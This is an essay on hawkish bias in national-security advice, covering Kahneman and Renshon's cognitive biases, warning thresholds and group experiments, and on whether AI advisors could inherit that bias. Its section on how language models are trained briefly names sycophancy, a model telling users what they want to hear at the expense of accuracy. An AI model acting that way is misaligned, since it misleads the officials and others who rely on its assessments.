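# Hawkish Bias in National-Security Advice and What It Implies for AI Advisors

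## What counts as hawkish advice, and when it is a bias

In the study of foreign policy, hawkish bias is a tendency to favor confrontation more than the evidence justifies. Hawks tend to recommend force, threats or more weapons, while doves tend to recommend concession, negotiation or restraint. Psychologists, historians and political scientists have long argued over whether government advisers on war lean hawkish for reasons other than the danger itself, such as habits of mind, careers, budgets and pressure to agree with colleagues. Most of the cases are American because American archives are unusually full and open. The argument now extends to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they can draft the threat assessments and option papers that human staffs produce, and they learn to write partly from the work of those staffs and of the scholars and journalists around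 them.

Advice is hawkish when it favors force, threats, arms buildups or distrust of a rival over concession, negotiation or restraint, and dovish when it favors the reverse. Distrust belongs in the definition because much advice recommends no policy. An estimate that a rival is preparing to attack, for example, proposes no policy but still pushes the reader toward one. Kahneman and Renshon's 2007 magazine article, *Why Hawks Win*, describes hawks mainly by their preference for coercion and military force. Their longer 2009 chapter, *Hawkish Biases*, puts suspicion first, ahead of hostility and aggression.

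"Hawkish" describes a piece of advice better than it describes a person. In Brookings' *The Insiders' Game* (2024), the transcript of a talk on her book of the same name, the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders uses former national security advisor John Bolton as her stock example of a hawk, then mentions that he had apparently just said that sending US forces into Mexico would be a terrible idea. The label is also relative. A proposal to send 20,000 more troops is dovish compared with sending 40,000 and hawkish compared with leaving.

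### Who gives the advice

A US president gets security advice from several sources. The National Security Council, which Congress created in 1947, brings the president together with the vice president, the secretaries of state and defense and a few other senior officials, while a national security advisor and a White House staff prepare its papers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who include the uniformed heads of the armed services, give military advice, chiefly through their chairman. The CIA and the other intelligence agencies estimate rivals' capabilities and intentions, and by custom do not recommend policy. Presidents also appoint panels of scientists, executives and former officials when they want advice from outside the agencies. The principal is the person who receives the advice and decides, whether a president, a prime minister or a defense minister.

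Advisors can influence a principal through counsel, control of the agenda and political pressure, according to China and the World Program's *The Role of Advisors* (2025), which summarizes a chapter by the political scientist Tyler Jost and three colleagues. The record of a meeting can therefore be an incomplete measure of hawkishness, because an advisor who never says anything hawkish can still produce a hawkish result by leaving negotiation off the list of options.

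### From a lean to a bias

A hawkish lean is an observed tendency to give hawkish advice, whether or not the facts justify it. Researchers can find one by counting recommendations. A hawkish bias is a lean that the evidence available to the advisor does not justify. Counting cannot establish a bias, because hawkish advice is sometimes right. Kahneman and Renshon, who argue that most known cognitive biases favor hawkish choices, give an example. They wish more European politicians of the 1930s had taken the hawkish view that Hitler's conduct came from his character, instead of excusing it as a reaction to the Treaty of Versailles. Whether advice proves right therefore does not settle whether it was biased.

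Kahneman and Renshon define bias statistically, as errors that run more often in one direction than the other. Drivers, for example, overrate their own skill far more often than they underrate it. In security advice, however, a one-sided record of errors can also come from good sense. Suppose an advisor thinks a missed attack would be nine times as bad as a needless mobilization. The advisor should then give a warning whenever the chance of attack exceeds one in ten, and most warnings given when the chance is between one in ten and one in two will turn out false. The advisor's judgment is at fault only if the advisor also describes a one-in-ten chance as likely. That is threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. In their magazine article, Kahneman and Renshon accept that a state can have good reasons to lean hawkish on purpose toward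 a dangerous adversary.

A lean can also come from what an advisor is in a position to know. Analysts can often observe how many forces a rival has and where it keeps them, while its domestic politics are harder to read. Schub argues in *Informing the Leader* that an advisor's office therefore shapes both the content of the advice and the uncertainty the advisor expresses. A president could then hear accurate advice that gives firm numbers about missiles but only hedged guesses about motives. Some scholars also use "bias" for a preference, which cannot be an error. Malis (2023), in a mathematical model of how leaders choose appointees, uses "ideological bias" to mean an appointee's willingness to use force for foreign policy ends. Two people can agree on every fact and probability and still differ in that willingness.

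A charge of bias therefore needs a standard, and the literature uses three, which can disagree about the same advisor.

The most natural standard for judging hawkish advice is later evidence. Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in the 1967 war, and the territory gave it room to keep Arab armies away from its borders. Yigal Allon, then deputy prime minister and foreign minister, wrote in 1976 that the Sinai was critical to Israel's defense. Israeli hawks fought hard against returning it and, by Kahneman and Renshon's account, came close to winning. Israel gave it up under the Camp David Accords of 1978, and Kahneman and Renshon say the decades of peace since then strongly suggest that the hawks were wrong. That seems fair as far as it goes, but the peace is compatible with a serious risk of war in 1978, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Israel had kept the land.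 Kahneman and Renshon warn of hindsight bias because past disasters make it easy to find flaws in people who can no longer defend themselves. A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast. A long run of forecasts with stated probabilities would be much stronger evidence, but advisors have seldom left such a record.

Another standard is whether the advice matched what the principal or the public wanted. In 2009 President Obama asked for a broad look at the war in Afghanistan. According to *Obama's Wars*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the journalist Bob Woodward's 2010 book, his only choices were two military alternatives, and the only real difference between them was the number of additional troops. Judged against his request, the advice was too narrow and leaned toward escalation. Yet the reviewer, Tom Hone, a retired member of the Naval War College faculty, calls the advisors'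 choice logical, since Obama had campaigned on prosecuting that war and they took him at his word. Whether the advice meets this standard therefore depends on whether it is compared with Obama's position as a candidate or his request as president a few months later.

When the public is the baseline, the standard is the conventional view of democracy, in which officials are what Saunders calls "faithful intermediaries" who turn voters' preferences into policy. She argues that presidents bargain with insiders first. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *The Insiders' Game*, an announcement of a talk on her book, lists these insiders as presidential advisers, legislators and military officials, whose preferences differ from those of ordinary voters. This bargaining makes it easier for presidents to get into wars, and she calls the result a hawkish bias. She insists that it doesn't require a shared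 "warmonger mindset". When Obama announced a troop increase at West Point in December 2009, his whole national security team sat in the front row, but she told Brookings that they had disagreed widely about what to do.

This standard measures an advisor's fidelity to the preferences of the country or president, not the accuracy of the advice. An advisor who tells a peace-minded country that an invasion is coming fails it, even if the invasion comes, while one who encourages a president's belligerence passes. Voters also want more than fidelity. In Saunders's account, they sensibly leave most of foreign policy to insiders and count on them to pull the fire alarm when something goes badly wrong, which calls for judgment more than obedience.

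We can avoid relying on history or politics by testing whether an advisor judges equivalent evidence the same way when only the framing changes. In an experiment that Kahneman and Renshon describe, Israeli Jews read an actual peace plan that Israelis had written. Those who believed that Palestinians had written it rated it less favorably than those who believed it came from their own government. Pro-Israeli Americans saw a hypothetical proposal as evenhanded when told it came from Israelis, and as slanted toward the Palestinians when told it came from Palestinians. The text was the same in each comparison, so the difference in judgment came from the attributed source.

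This test works even if nobody knows whether the plan was any good. It can reveal an inconsistency, but it can't show whether readers were too hard on the Palestinians' plan or too easy on their own government's. Authorship can also be real evidence, since a rival may have seen a loophole that the reader missed, and Kahneman and Renshon agree that leaders have a duty to be wary of such offers. An advisor who distrusts every proposal equally, whatever its source, will pass the test. The test does suit language models, because a researcher can give a model the same crisis a thousand times and change only the country's name, whereas a secretary of defense would remember the earlier versions.

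If a British official in the 1930s had urged rearmament because he rejected every German proposal unread, later events would have vindicated him, a public that wanted peace would have disowned him, and the framing test would have revealed his bias. Hawkish bias in the strict sense is a lean that the available evidence does not justify. The framing test and the later record are the relevant tools for detecting it, though both are indirect. The wishes of presidents and voters bear on whether advisors serve the people they work for, a serious but separate question.

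### Arms races

Later evidence is harder to use when judging advice about weapons programs, because following advice to build can change that evidence. An arms race is a buildup in which rivals add weapons largely in response to each other or to what they expect of each other. Two countries may instead arm at the same time for unrelated reasons. For example, one may fear a third country while the other wants to keep its shipyards open. They are not in an arms race, although a chart of their arsenals could look the same.

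A toy calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose each of two states wants 50 missiles for reasons of its own, plus 80 percent of the number the other has. Both arsenals settle at 250. Now suppose that advisors in one state, with no new facts, persuade their government that it needs 20 more missiles than this formula gives. As each government responds to the other, the arsenals settle at about 306 and 294. The rival now has 44 more missiles than before, and the advisors who had called it a growing threat can cite the increase as evidence. If each state instead insists on having 10 percent more missiles than the other, both arsenals keep growing without limit.

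The example depends on the assumption that the rival reacts. If the rival was going to build regardless, the same advisors would look prudent and restraint would look foolish. Judging how far a given buildup was a reaction requires the archives of both sides. A long peace after a buildup doesn't show that the buildup was needed, because peace could follow whether it deterred an attack or there was no attack to deter.

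### How a language model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. In pre-training, the first stage, developers run it over an enormous body of writing and adjust the numbers after each guess to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The model picks up regularities in how people write about war at this stage, without anyone having selected them. In supervised fine-tuning, people write or choose example answers, and developers adjust the model to imitate them so that it answers questions. In preference training, human or automated judges compare answers, and developers adjust the model toward the kind the judges rate higher, often using a second model that predicts the ratings. One known side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they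 want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Developers also train recent models heavily on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, but questions such as whether to blockade a port can't be checked in this way. Once the model is in use, the instructions and documents an agency supplies steer its answers further without changing its numbers.

### The argument in five premises

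An AI advisor is an AI system, usually a large language model, that gives officials assessments, options or recommendations. The worry that such systems will pass on a human hawkish bias depends on five premises, and a different kind of evidence would refute each one.

1. *Human security advice leans hawkish.* Records of what advisors actually recommended, across many decisions, would refute this if dovish advice turned out to be about as common as hawkish advice, or if the direction changed with the person and the situation and showed no general tilt. Famous cases cannot settle it either way, since people remember the advice that led to wars.

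2. *Identifiable causes, and not only real threats, produce the lean.* The premise fails if the lean rises and falls with what rivals actually have and do, and vanishes once researchers hold those things constant. It would also be in trouble if advisors with no budget, career or reputation at stake gave the same counsel as those with all three.

3. *Some of these causes leave traces in written strategy or in judges' approval.* A fear of blame might shape what an official says in a room and never reach paper. To refute the premise, one would show that the body of strategic writing is balanced or dovish, and that judges rate hawkish and dovish answers of equal quality equally.

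4. *AI advisors learn from those traces.* Here experiments on the models themselves can decide. If developers add or remove hawkish writing, or change the judges, and the resulting advice stays the same, then the traces are not what drives it. Later training might also wash out whatever the earlier stages put in.

5. *Officials act on the advice.* This one fails if officials with an AI advisor decide as they would have without it, because they ignore it, discount its slant, or use it only to summarize documents.

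The premises are not equally important for AI. If the first or second is false, a model might still give hawkish advice because it learned from thrillers and war games to favor escalation in a way that no working advisor does. The record of human advice would then be a poor guide to the model's bias, and only testing the model could reveal it.

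## Cognitive biases that favor hawkish choices

Psychological biases can lead people to misjudge a conflict even when they have no budget to defend and no career at risk. Daniel Kahneman, who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics for work on how people decide under uncertainty, and Jonathan Renshon listed the biases that psychologists had uncovered in 40 years of research. In a 2007 article, they reported that every bias on the list favored hawks. They qualified this to "almost without exception" in a 2009 chapter and restated the claim in 2017.

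Kahneman and Renshon contend that when a leader hears a hawk and a dove disagree, the leader's own biases will make the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they should be. Advisors have the same kind of mind, so they would tend to make the same mistakes when forming their advice. However, most of the experiments behind these biases had nothing to do with war, so applying them to national-security decisions is an inference. Kahneman and Renshon treat each bias as a hypothesis for historians to check against evidence of what leaders believed, wanted and feared at the time.

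### Overconfidence

People overrate their abilities and their control over events, and they expect their own futures to go better than other people's. In one survey, 94 percent of university professors rated themselves better teachers than the average at their institution. People who pressed a button to make a color appear on a screen thought they had substantial control over it even when a computer determined the result. Small-business founders typically put their chance of success at 80 percent or more, but only about a third of small businesses succeed. The pattern may not be universal, since one study found much less unrealistic optimism among Japanese than among Canadians.

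Overconfidence can cause a war by removing every settlement that both sides would accept. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both believe that the first state would win 60 percent of the time, the first expects 50 from fighting and the second expects 30. Any split that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is then better than war for both. If instead the first state puts its own chance of winning at 75 percent and the second puts its own at 55, the first will refuse anything under 65 and the second anything under 45. Those demands add up to 110, so no split can satisfy both. Kahneman and Renshon say that wars generally occur when rivals' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 percent. In this example the sum has to pass 120, because the cost of fighting leaves room for a deal when the two sides are only slightly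 overconfident.

Almost every decision maker in the First World War predicted a fairly quick and easy victory for his own side. Noël de Castelnau, whom Kahneman and Renshon identify as chief of staff of the French army at the start of the war, claimed he could conquer Europe with 700,000 men.

Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues tested the link between confidence and aggression in a 2006 wargame. They recruited 200 players from the area around Cambridge, Massachusetts, not all of them students, and asked them to rank themselves against the other players before the game. In each of six rounds, players could negotiate, surrender, fight, threaten or do nothing, and they divided a fictional country's wealth among its military, infrastructure and cash reserves. The researchers paid the players and told them to expect a bonus for winning, which they could do with a variety of strategies.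 Players who launched unprovoked attacks had ranked themselves about 60th on average, while those who avoided war had ranked themselves about 75th. Accurate self-rankings would average about 100, so the peaceful players overrated themselves too. Players who expected to do better tended to do worse.

The result is suggestive, but the link between confidence and attack was statistically significant only for men. The researchers also did not manipulate the players' confidence, so a quarrelsome temperament could have caused both the high self-rankings and the attacks.

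Optimism can also favor doves. Kahneman and Renshon concede that leaders can be too hopeful about negotiating a peaceful settlement, and that the effect of optimism is less clear in a tense situation that could still go either way. Generals can also be too pessimistic. American Heritage's *Optimism in War* gives the example of the British and French generals who underestimated their chances against Hitler between 1936 and 1939, and whose statesmen listened to them.

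The evidence on overconfidence counts against a common objection to all of this work, that officials with years of experience might know better than students. Kahneman and Renshon cite an experiment in which professional financial analysts, making predictions in their own field, were as overconfident as students. More directly, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident. The questions covered international military, political and economic affairs, and included both checkable facts and forecasts. Military education institutions gave the surveys as part of their core courses, according to ScienceBlog, and in most groups over 90 percent of the officials took part, so it is unlikely that only the most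 confident answered. In Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), Friedman compares the officials to the undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals he had surveyed in the same way.

Friedman also found that the officials were prone to false positives, meaning they tended to judge false statements true. He tested this by reversing questions. In some surveys, half the officials estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. If people have no bias toward "yes", the average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100 percent. A higher total means that people lean toward whatever statement the question contains.

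These findings concern a different kind of overconfidence from the one in the wargame. Friedman measured whether officials were more certain than was justified, and an official can be much too certain that a war will go badly. The tilt toward "yes" also has no fixed political direction. It would make officials overestimate the chance of "yes" equally for "Is the rival preparing to attack?" and "Will the rival keep the agreement?" Warning staffs probably work on the first kind of question more often, which would make the tilt hawkish in practice, though this would be partly due to the choice of questions.

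Two minutes of training with data on patterns of overconfidence significantly improved officials' judgments, mostly by making them more cautious. Putting numbers on probabilities has had more mixed results. In the survey experiments reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. When they had to supply the numbers themselves, they became more overconfident, especially the weakest assessors.

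### Misreading a rival, and being misread

The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain people's behavior too much by their character and too little by their circumstances. In a classic experiment published in 1967, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had participants read short essays for or against Fidel Castro. They told some readers that the writers had chosen which side to argue, and others that the writers had no choice. Readers' estimates of the writers' real attitudes followed the essay's position even when they knew the writer had no choice, though less closely.

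Neither learning about the error nor thinking harder seems to correct it. Students who had studied the error kept making it. In another experiment, people who spent several minutes imagining the motives and strategies of the other players in a computer game became more suspicious of them. Such rumination also made people more confident in their mistaken judgments. This is a problem for intelligence agencies, since a large part of an analyst's work is imagining a rival's motives at length.

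The error also depends on whether people like those they are judging. They attribute good behavior by people they like, and bad behavior by people they dislike, to character, and they attribute behavior that surprises them to circumstances. Daniel Heradstveit found the same pattern when he interviewed political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria. When a distrusted government makes a threat, observers conclude that it is hostile. When it makes a concession, they conclude that it had to, so a hawk can keep the same view of a rival whatever the rival does.

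Matthew Continetti, a conservative journalist who debated the thesis in 2007, objected that doves make this attribution error as often as hawks. *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (Opinio Juris, 2007) summarizes his argument that hawks take a rival's hostility at face value, while doves do the same with docility. The attribution experiments partly support him, because the error strengthens whatever the observer already believes. A leader who trusts a foreign government will explain away its troop movements as easily as a suspicious leader explains away its concessions. Kahneman and Renshon limit their claim about this error to conflicts where hostility and suspicion already exist. The claim holds up in those conflicts, but it does not follow that leaders generally overestimate the hostility of foreign governments.

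The illusion of transparency is the tendency to overestimate how clearly other people can see one's thoughts and feelings. Players in a truth-telling game overestimated how easily others could spot their lies, and witnesses to a staged emergency thought their concern was obvious when it wasn't. Negotiators overestimated how well the other side understood their preferences. A government with peaceful intentions may therefore see no need to reassure others.

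Kahneman and Renshon's example is Korea in the autumn of 1950. United Nations forces under American command were driving north toward the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from China. Secretary of State Dean Acheson was convinced that the Chinese could have no evidence that these forces threatened them. China had already warned that it would intervene if any troops other than South Koreans crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. It sent almost 800,000 troops and at one point pushed the American and South Korean forces well south of Seoul. The Americans took the attack as proof of deep hostility because they believed they had done nothing to provoke it.

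The example assumes that China intervened in reaction to the advance, and Kahneman and Renshon say only that some historians read it that way. The same illusion could also weaken deterrence. A government that believes its resolve to defend an ally is obvious may never state it, and a rival may attack because it doubts that the government would fight. Either case might lead to more wars, but only the first involves hawkish advice.

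### Offers and concessions

Reactive devaluation means discounting an offer because a rival made it. In the peace-plan experiment, Israeli Jews liked an Israeli plan less when they thought Palestinians had written it. The researchers also found the effect within Israel. Jewish hawks thought a proposal was bad for Israel and good for the Palestinians when they believed it came from Yitzhak Rabin's dovish government, while Israeli Arabs thought the opposite. Between governments, this bias helps keep conflicts going. Matthew Yglesias, who debated Continetti, thought it often led governments to rebuff diplomatic approaches by mistake. Inside a cabinet, though, it could just as easily lead doves to reject a sound plan because a hawk proposed it.

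Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, makes concessions even harder. In a classroom experiment, Kahneman and two economists gave half the participants a coffee mug and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. The rest could choose between a mug and money, and named the amount they would consider equal to the mug. Both groups were in effect choosing whether to go home with a mug or with cash. The owners valued the mug at $7.12 and the others at $3.50, because people experience giving up something they own as a loss.

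In Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, Renshon estimated that a loss has around 2.5 times the psychological impact of an equal gain and applied the idea to arms control. If two rivals each agree to scrap 100 missiles, each feels its own cut as a loss of 250 and the other's as a gain of 100, so a balanced treaty feels to both like a loss of 150. To feel that it had broken even, each would need its rival to scrap 250 missiles for its own 100, and they can't both get that. Fear of trusting a rival who then cheats makes both sides more reluctant to agree.

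Conquered territory creates a similar problem, because people get used to gains faster than to losses. The winner soon regards captured land as its own and will make large sacrifices to keep it, while the loser still regards it as stolen. As a result, each side thinks it is the one with something to lose.

Experience may matter more for loss aversion than for overconfidence. Loss aversion does not apply to goods that people hold in order to trade, so a government that built missiles as bargaining chips should part with them more easily. Experienced traders in sports memorabilia also show little loss aversion, even for things they bought to keep. But these traders make thousands of exchanges and soon learn how each turned out, while a foreign minister may negotiate one arms treaty in a career.

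Loss aversion also favors the status quo, which is often the dovish choice. When Harvard added new health plans, existing employees mostly kept the plans they had, while new employees with the same options chose differently. Most people will also refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, although it pays $50 on average. A leader whose country is at peace and who shared this aversion would turn down a war with similar odds and payoffs. Loss aversion can therefore explain both why a government holds on to captured territory and why one content with what it has might never try to capture any.

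### A sure loss against a gamble

That caution disappears when every option looks like a loss. In their article, Kahneman and Renshon offer a choice between a sure loss of $890 and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing nothing. The average loss from the gamble is $900 (0.9 × $1,000), $10 more than the sure loss, yet a large majority choose it. In the chapter, the sure loss is $900, the same as the gamble's average loss, so a preference for the gamble reflects only a taste for risk.

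Prospect theory, which Kahneman developed with Amos Tversky, gives two reasons why people tend to prefer a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $900. The pain of a loss grows more slowly as the loss gets bigger, so losing $1,000 hurts only a little more than losing $900. People also give a certain outcome more weight than a probable one. Suppose that losing $1,000 feels like 100 units of pain and losing $900 feels like 92, and that people treat a 90 percent chance as if it were 80 percent. The gamble then feels like 80 units and the sure loss like 92. If people weighted the probability accurately, the gamble would feel like 90, almost as bad as the sure loss. This fits Kahneman and Renshon's view that the extra weight on certainty is probably the more important cause.

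A government that is losing a war must choose between withdrawing, which is a sure loss, and fighting on, which offers some chance of avoiding that loss. Kahneman and Renshon find this choice at many points in the Vietnam War and in the debate over Iraq that was under way as they wrote. They add that a leader who has brought a country to the brink of defeat may have little more to lose personally by continuing, which is more a matter of incentives than of psychology.

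When the outcomes are gains, the preference reverses, and a large majority take a sure $850 over a 90 percent chance of $1,000. The bias therefore depends on what people take as their starting point. A president might respond differently if an advisor described withdrawal as saving lives from now on instead of giving up territory. Researchers can test a language model for the same effect by describing one crisis as a loss and then as a gain.

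Certainty also distorts judgments when it is conditional. Kahneman and Tversky described a game in which players have a 25 percent chance of reaching a second stage. Players had to choose in advance what they would get if they reached it, either a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45, and 74 percent chose the sure $30. Other participants chose between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45, which are the same overall odds, and 58 percent chose the $45. Most people in the first version seem to have ignored the 75 percent chance of never reaching the second stage.

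Kahneman and Renshon see pseudo-certainty, the error of weighing options as if war were certain, in the Israeli debate over returning the Sinai to Egypt. The land would certainly help if war came, but keeping it could make war more likely. Suppose that if Israel kept the Sinai, it would face a 40 percent chance of war and a 10 percent chance of losing if war came. If it returned the land, those chances would be 10 percent and 20 percent. The overall chance of a lost war would then be 4 percent if Israel kept the land and 2 percent if it returned it. Someone who assumes war will come compares only the 10 percent and 20 percent chances of losing, and so keeps the land. These numbers are made up, and others would favor keeping the land, but no one can tell which choice is safer without estimating the chance of war.

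### Groups

Governments rarely leave such choices to one person, so the errors of individuals might cancel out in discussion. Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) with three large online experiments. They studied reactive devaluation, risk-seeking when facing losses, and intentionality bias, all of which other researchers had linked to hawkish choices. Intentionality bias is the tendency to think an action is more likely to be deliberate the more harm it does. As an example, Kertzer says in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* that we think nothing of it when a passerby brushes against us, but suspect an attack when one slams into us.

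The researchers compared individuals with groups, some of which had a hierarchy while others decided as equals. Some groups were also more diverse than others. The groups showed as much bias as individuals, and neither structure reduced it significantly. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Kertzer told the Gazette that discussion may even increase risk-taking when people face losses.

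Kertzer and colleagues conclude that psychological theories of foreign policy can carry over from individuals to groups better than some critics had thought. That seems right for these three biases, though a group recruited online lacks the shared history and loyalties of a cabinet, which could make the biases weaker or stronger. The experiments also do not address whether biases in general favor hawks, because the researchers chose biases already thought to do so.

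### Whether the list is complete

The choice of biases is the weakest part of Kahneman and Renshon's case. On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks he is probably much more dovish than either of them, complained that they should have asked whether each bias could also lead to dovish errors, and whether it does. He also thought they had missed some hawkish biases. For example, people may endorse standing up for their country because it sounds better than swallowing their pride or admitting that the other side has reasonable grievances.

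Kahneman and Renshon's own evidence suggests several possible answers to Caplan's question. Loss aversion favors the status quo, people are cautious about gains, attribution errors work in favor of a trusted government, and optimists can put too much faith in talks. Kahneman and Renshon end the chapter by calling the hawkish pattern "a chance observation". They found no deep reason for it and do not claim that it has no exceptions. Their evidence better supports a narrower claim. Once two governments distrust each other and at least one thinks it is losing, several well-documented biases push toward more conflict, and it is hard to name as many that push the other way. It is unclear which way the biases push a country at peace that is deciding whether to start a war.

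Biases can also offset each other, so correcting them one at a time is risky. Suppose a state would gain 200 from winning a war and lose 100 from losing it, at even odds. Counting only its own gains and losses, the state gains 50 on average. A leader who feels losses 2.5 times as strongly as gains would refuse, since 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25. If the same leader wrongly believes that the chance of victory is 60 percent, the result becomes 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 250 = 20, and the leader accepts. Correcting only the overconfidence would lead the leader to refuse a war that benefits the state on average. Training can also worsen the bias it targets. Renshon described a negotiation exercise at Harvard Business School in which a warning about overconfidence helped, but also an experiment in which making people more aware of the fundamental attribution error made it worse.

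The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the biases are mistakes. In *Do Biases Favor Hawks?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that overconfidence must have helped our ancestors more than it hurt them, perhaps because confidence is a credible signal of ability, and that it might help nations in the same way. Foreign Policy printed a letter from him with a reply from Kahneman and Renshon, and he reproduced both in *Disagreement Case Study*. Kahneman and Renshon answered that human thinking evolved when people lived in bands of fewer than 100. Even if it produced the right amount of aggression toward other small bands, they saw no reason to trust it in an age of ballistic missiles and nuclear weapons. Hanson objected that he had never called the biases perfect, only said that nobody knew whether people had too much or too little of them.

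Some later work supports Hanson's side. In 2011 Johnson, who had led the wargame study, published *Fortune Favours the Bold* with Nils Weidmann and Lars-Erik Cederman. *Fortune Favours the Bold* presents a computer model in which overconfidence in war gives states an advantage. A state can gain on its rivals this way while all of them together fight more wars, so the model doesn't show that overconfidence is good for the world. A forecast of easy victory that the evidence doesn't support is also still biased, even if the army that believes it fights better. Hanson has a point about how persuasive hawks "deserve to be", since that depends on what happens when leaders follow their advice, which laboratory experiments on mugs and essays can't show.

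Hanson was about evenly divided between error and adaptation as explanations for hawkish bias. He gave half of the weight on adaptation to Caplan's suggestion that tough talk helps the speaker, not the group, because colleagues hear it as a sign of loyalty. If Caplan is right, better judgment alone would not make advisors less hawkish, since an advisor who saw the danger accurately would still have a reason to exaggerate it.

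## Blame for missed threats and for false alarms

An analyst can err by failing to warn of a real threat (a miss) or by warning of one that does not exist (a false alarm). If superiors, legislators and the press punish misses more harshly, even an honest and accurate analyst with no wish to sound tough will warn more often than the country would want.

### The warning threshold

Let p be the probability that a threat is real, F the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss. A warning does harm only if the threat is not real, and silence does harm only if it is, so the average harm is (1 − p) × F from warning and p × M from silence. Warning does less harm on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F/(F + M).

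Suppose a false alarm does the state 5 units of harm and a miss does 10. The state should want a warning whenever the probability of a threat exceeds 5/15, or one in three. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm to the analyst's career and a miss does 20, the analyst's threshold is 1/21, or about one in twenty. Each threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so career harm and national harm don't need a common unit. The same rule applies to anyone held responsible for a warning, including an official who has to answer for an AI advisor's errors.

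If the true probability is 10 percent, the analyst loses 0.9 on average by warning and 2 by staying silent, so the analyst warns. Over 100 such cases, the analyst warns every time and is wrong about 90 times. If the state acts on each warning, it loses 450 from the 90 false alarms, whereas it would have lost 100 from ten misses.

The analyst in this example has not lied. The harm comes from the principal treating the warning as a yes-or-no signal and assuming that the danger has passed the state's threshold, when it has passed only the analyst's. If the analyst writes "a 10 percent chance" instead, the principal can decide whether that is high enough to act on. Changing the figure to "35 percent" to get a hearing would inflate the threat.

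Separately, a state may itself prefer caution and reasonably choose a threshold far below one in three. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, cite an account in which Vice President Dick Cheney found even a 1 percent chance of missing Iraqi weapons intolerable. By the rule above, that stance implies a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers think leaders may defend such a weighting in public but should not press analysts for higher estimates.

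One proposal is to score analysts on the probabilities they state, which would separate estimating a threat from deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. The Brier score, which Friedman used in his surveys, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For a threat with a true probability of 10 percent, an analyst who says 10 percent will average 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, while one who says 35 percent will average about 0.15. Inflation therefore shows up in an analyst's scores over many forecasts. Politicians may not welcome this, because they would then have to say how many false alarms they would accept.

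### Whether misses always cost more

The argument for over-warning depends on missed threats drawing more blame than false alarms. This seems plausible because an attack causes visible damage and prompts an inquiry, but false alarms also do harm, which can fall on the same person who would be blamed for a miss.

*Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts's influential article on why intelligence fails, describes how a false alarm weakened the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar. The Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did that October. When no attack came in May, Elazar lost credibility, and he complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he was right about the threat but failed to persuade his colleagues, and Egypt and Syria attacked that month. He resigned the following year, after an official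 inquiry blamed him for the army's lack of readiness.

Betts's notes also include a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war, and every year he denied it. He said he was wrong only twice. By that count he was right in 46 of 48 years, and a colleague who predicted war every year would have raised 46 false alarms. Predicting war every year would have served Britain better only if a miss was more than 23 times as bad as a false alarm, which may well have been true because the misses were world wars. The official kept his post despite missing both.

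False alarms are also hard to count. If a warning leads a government to mobilize and the attacker then cancels, the warning looks false, and critics may blame the analyst even though the warning worked. Betts argues that authorities often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, so major failures stem more from leaders' psychology than from analysts who overlook evidence. One reason leaders ignore warnings is that acting on them is risky. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, a trade commentary, contends that people who act prudently on a warning suffer professionally when the danger does not appear. This claim is based on experience, without data, and concerns the officials who respond more than the analysts who warn. If it is right, analysts who warn readily could be advising officials who are reluctant to act.

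Tetlock and Mellers think that blame swings between missed threats and false alarms, a pattern they call "accountability ping-pong". After critics attack an agency for a miss, it lowers its threshold for warnings. It then issues more false alarms, gets a reputation for crying wolf, and raises its threshold until the next miss. In their chapter in the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), they call the resulting rule "don't make the last mistake" and say that following it doesn't improve accuracy in the long run.

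Suppose two equally skilled forecasters must pick out the unstable regimes from 100 unstable and 100 stable ones. The evidence for the two kinds overlaps, so both will make errors. The forecaster who fears false alarms might catch 50 of the unstable regimes and wrongly flag 16 stable ones, while the one who fears misses might catch 84 and wrongly flag 50. If criticism for misses leads the first forecaster to flag regimes as readily as the second, he will catch 34 more unstable regimes but also raise 34 more false alarms. Catching 84 with only 16 false alarms would require better evidence or better methods.

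Tetlock and Mellers call their curves speculative because nobody had measured where the agencies' thresholds were. Their two main examples are the attacks of September 11, 2001, which the agencies missed, and the weapons they wrongly believed Iraq had. The mechanism is clear and fits both examples, but a theory that predicts swings in either direction is easy to fit to a few famous failures.

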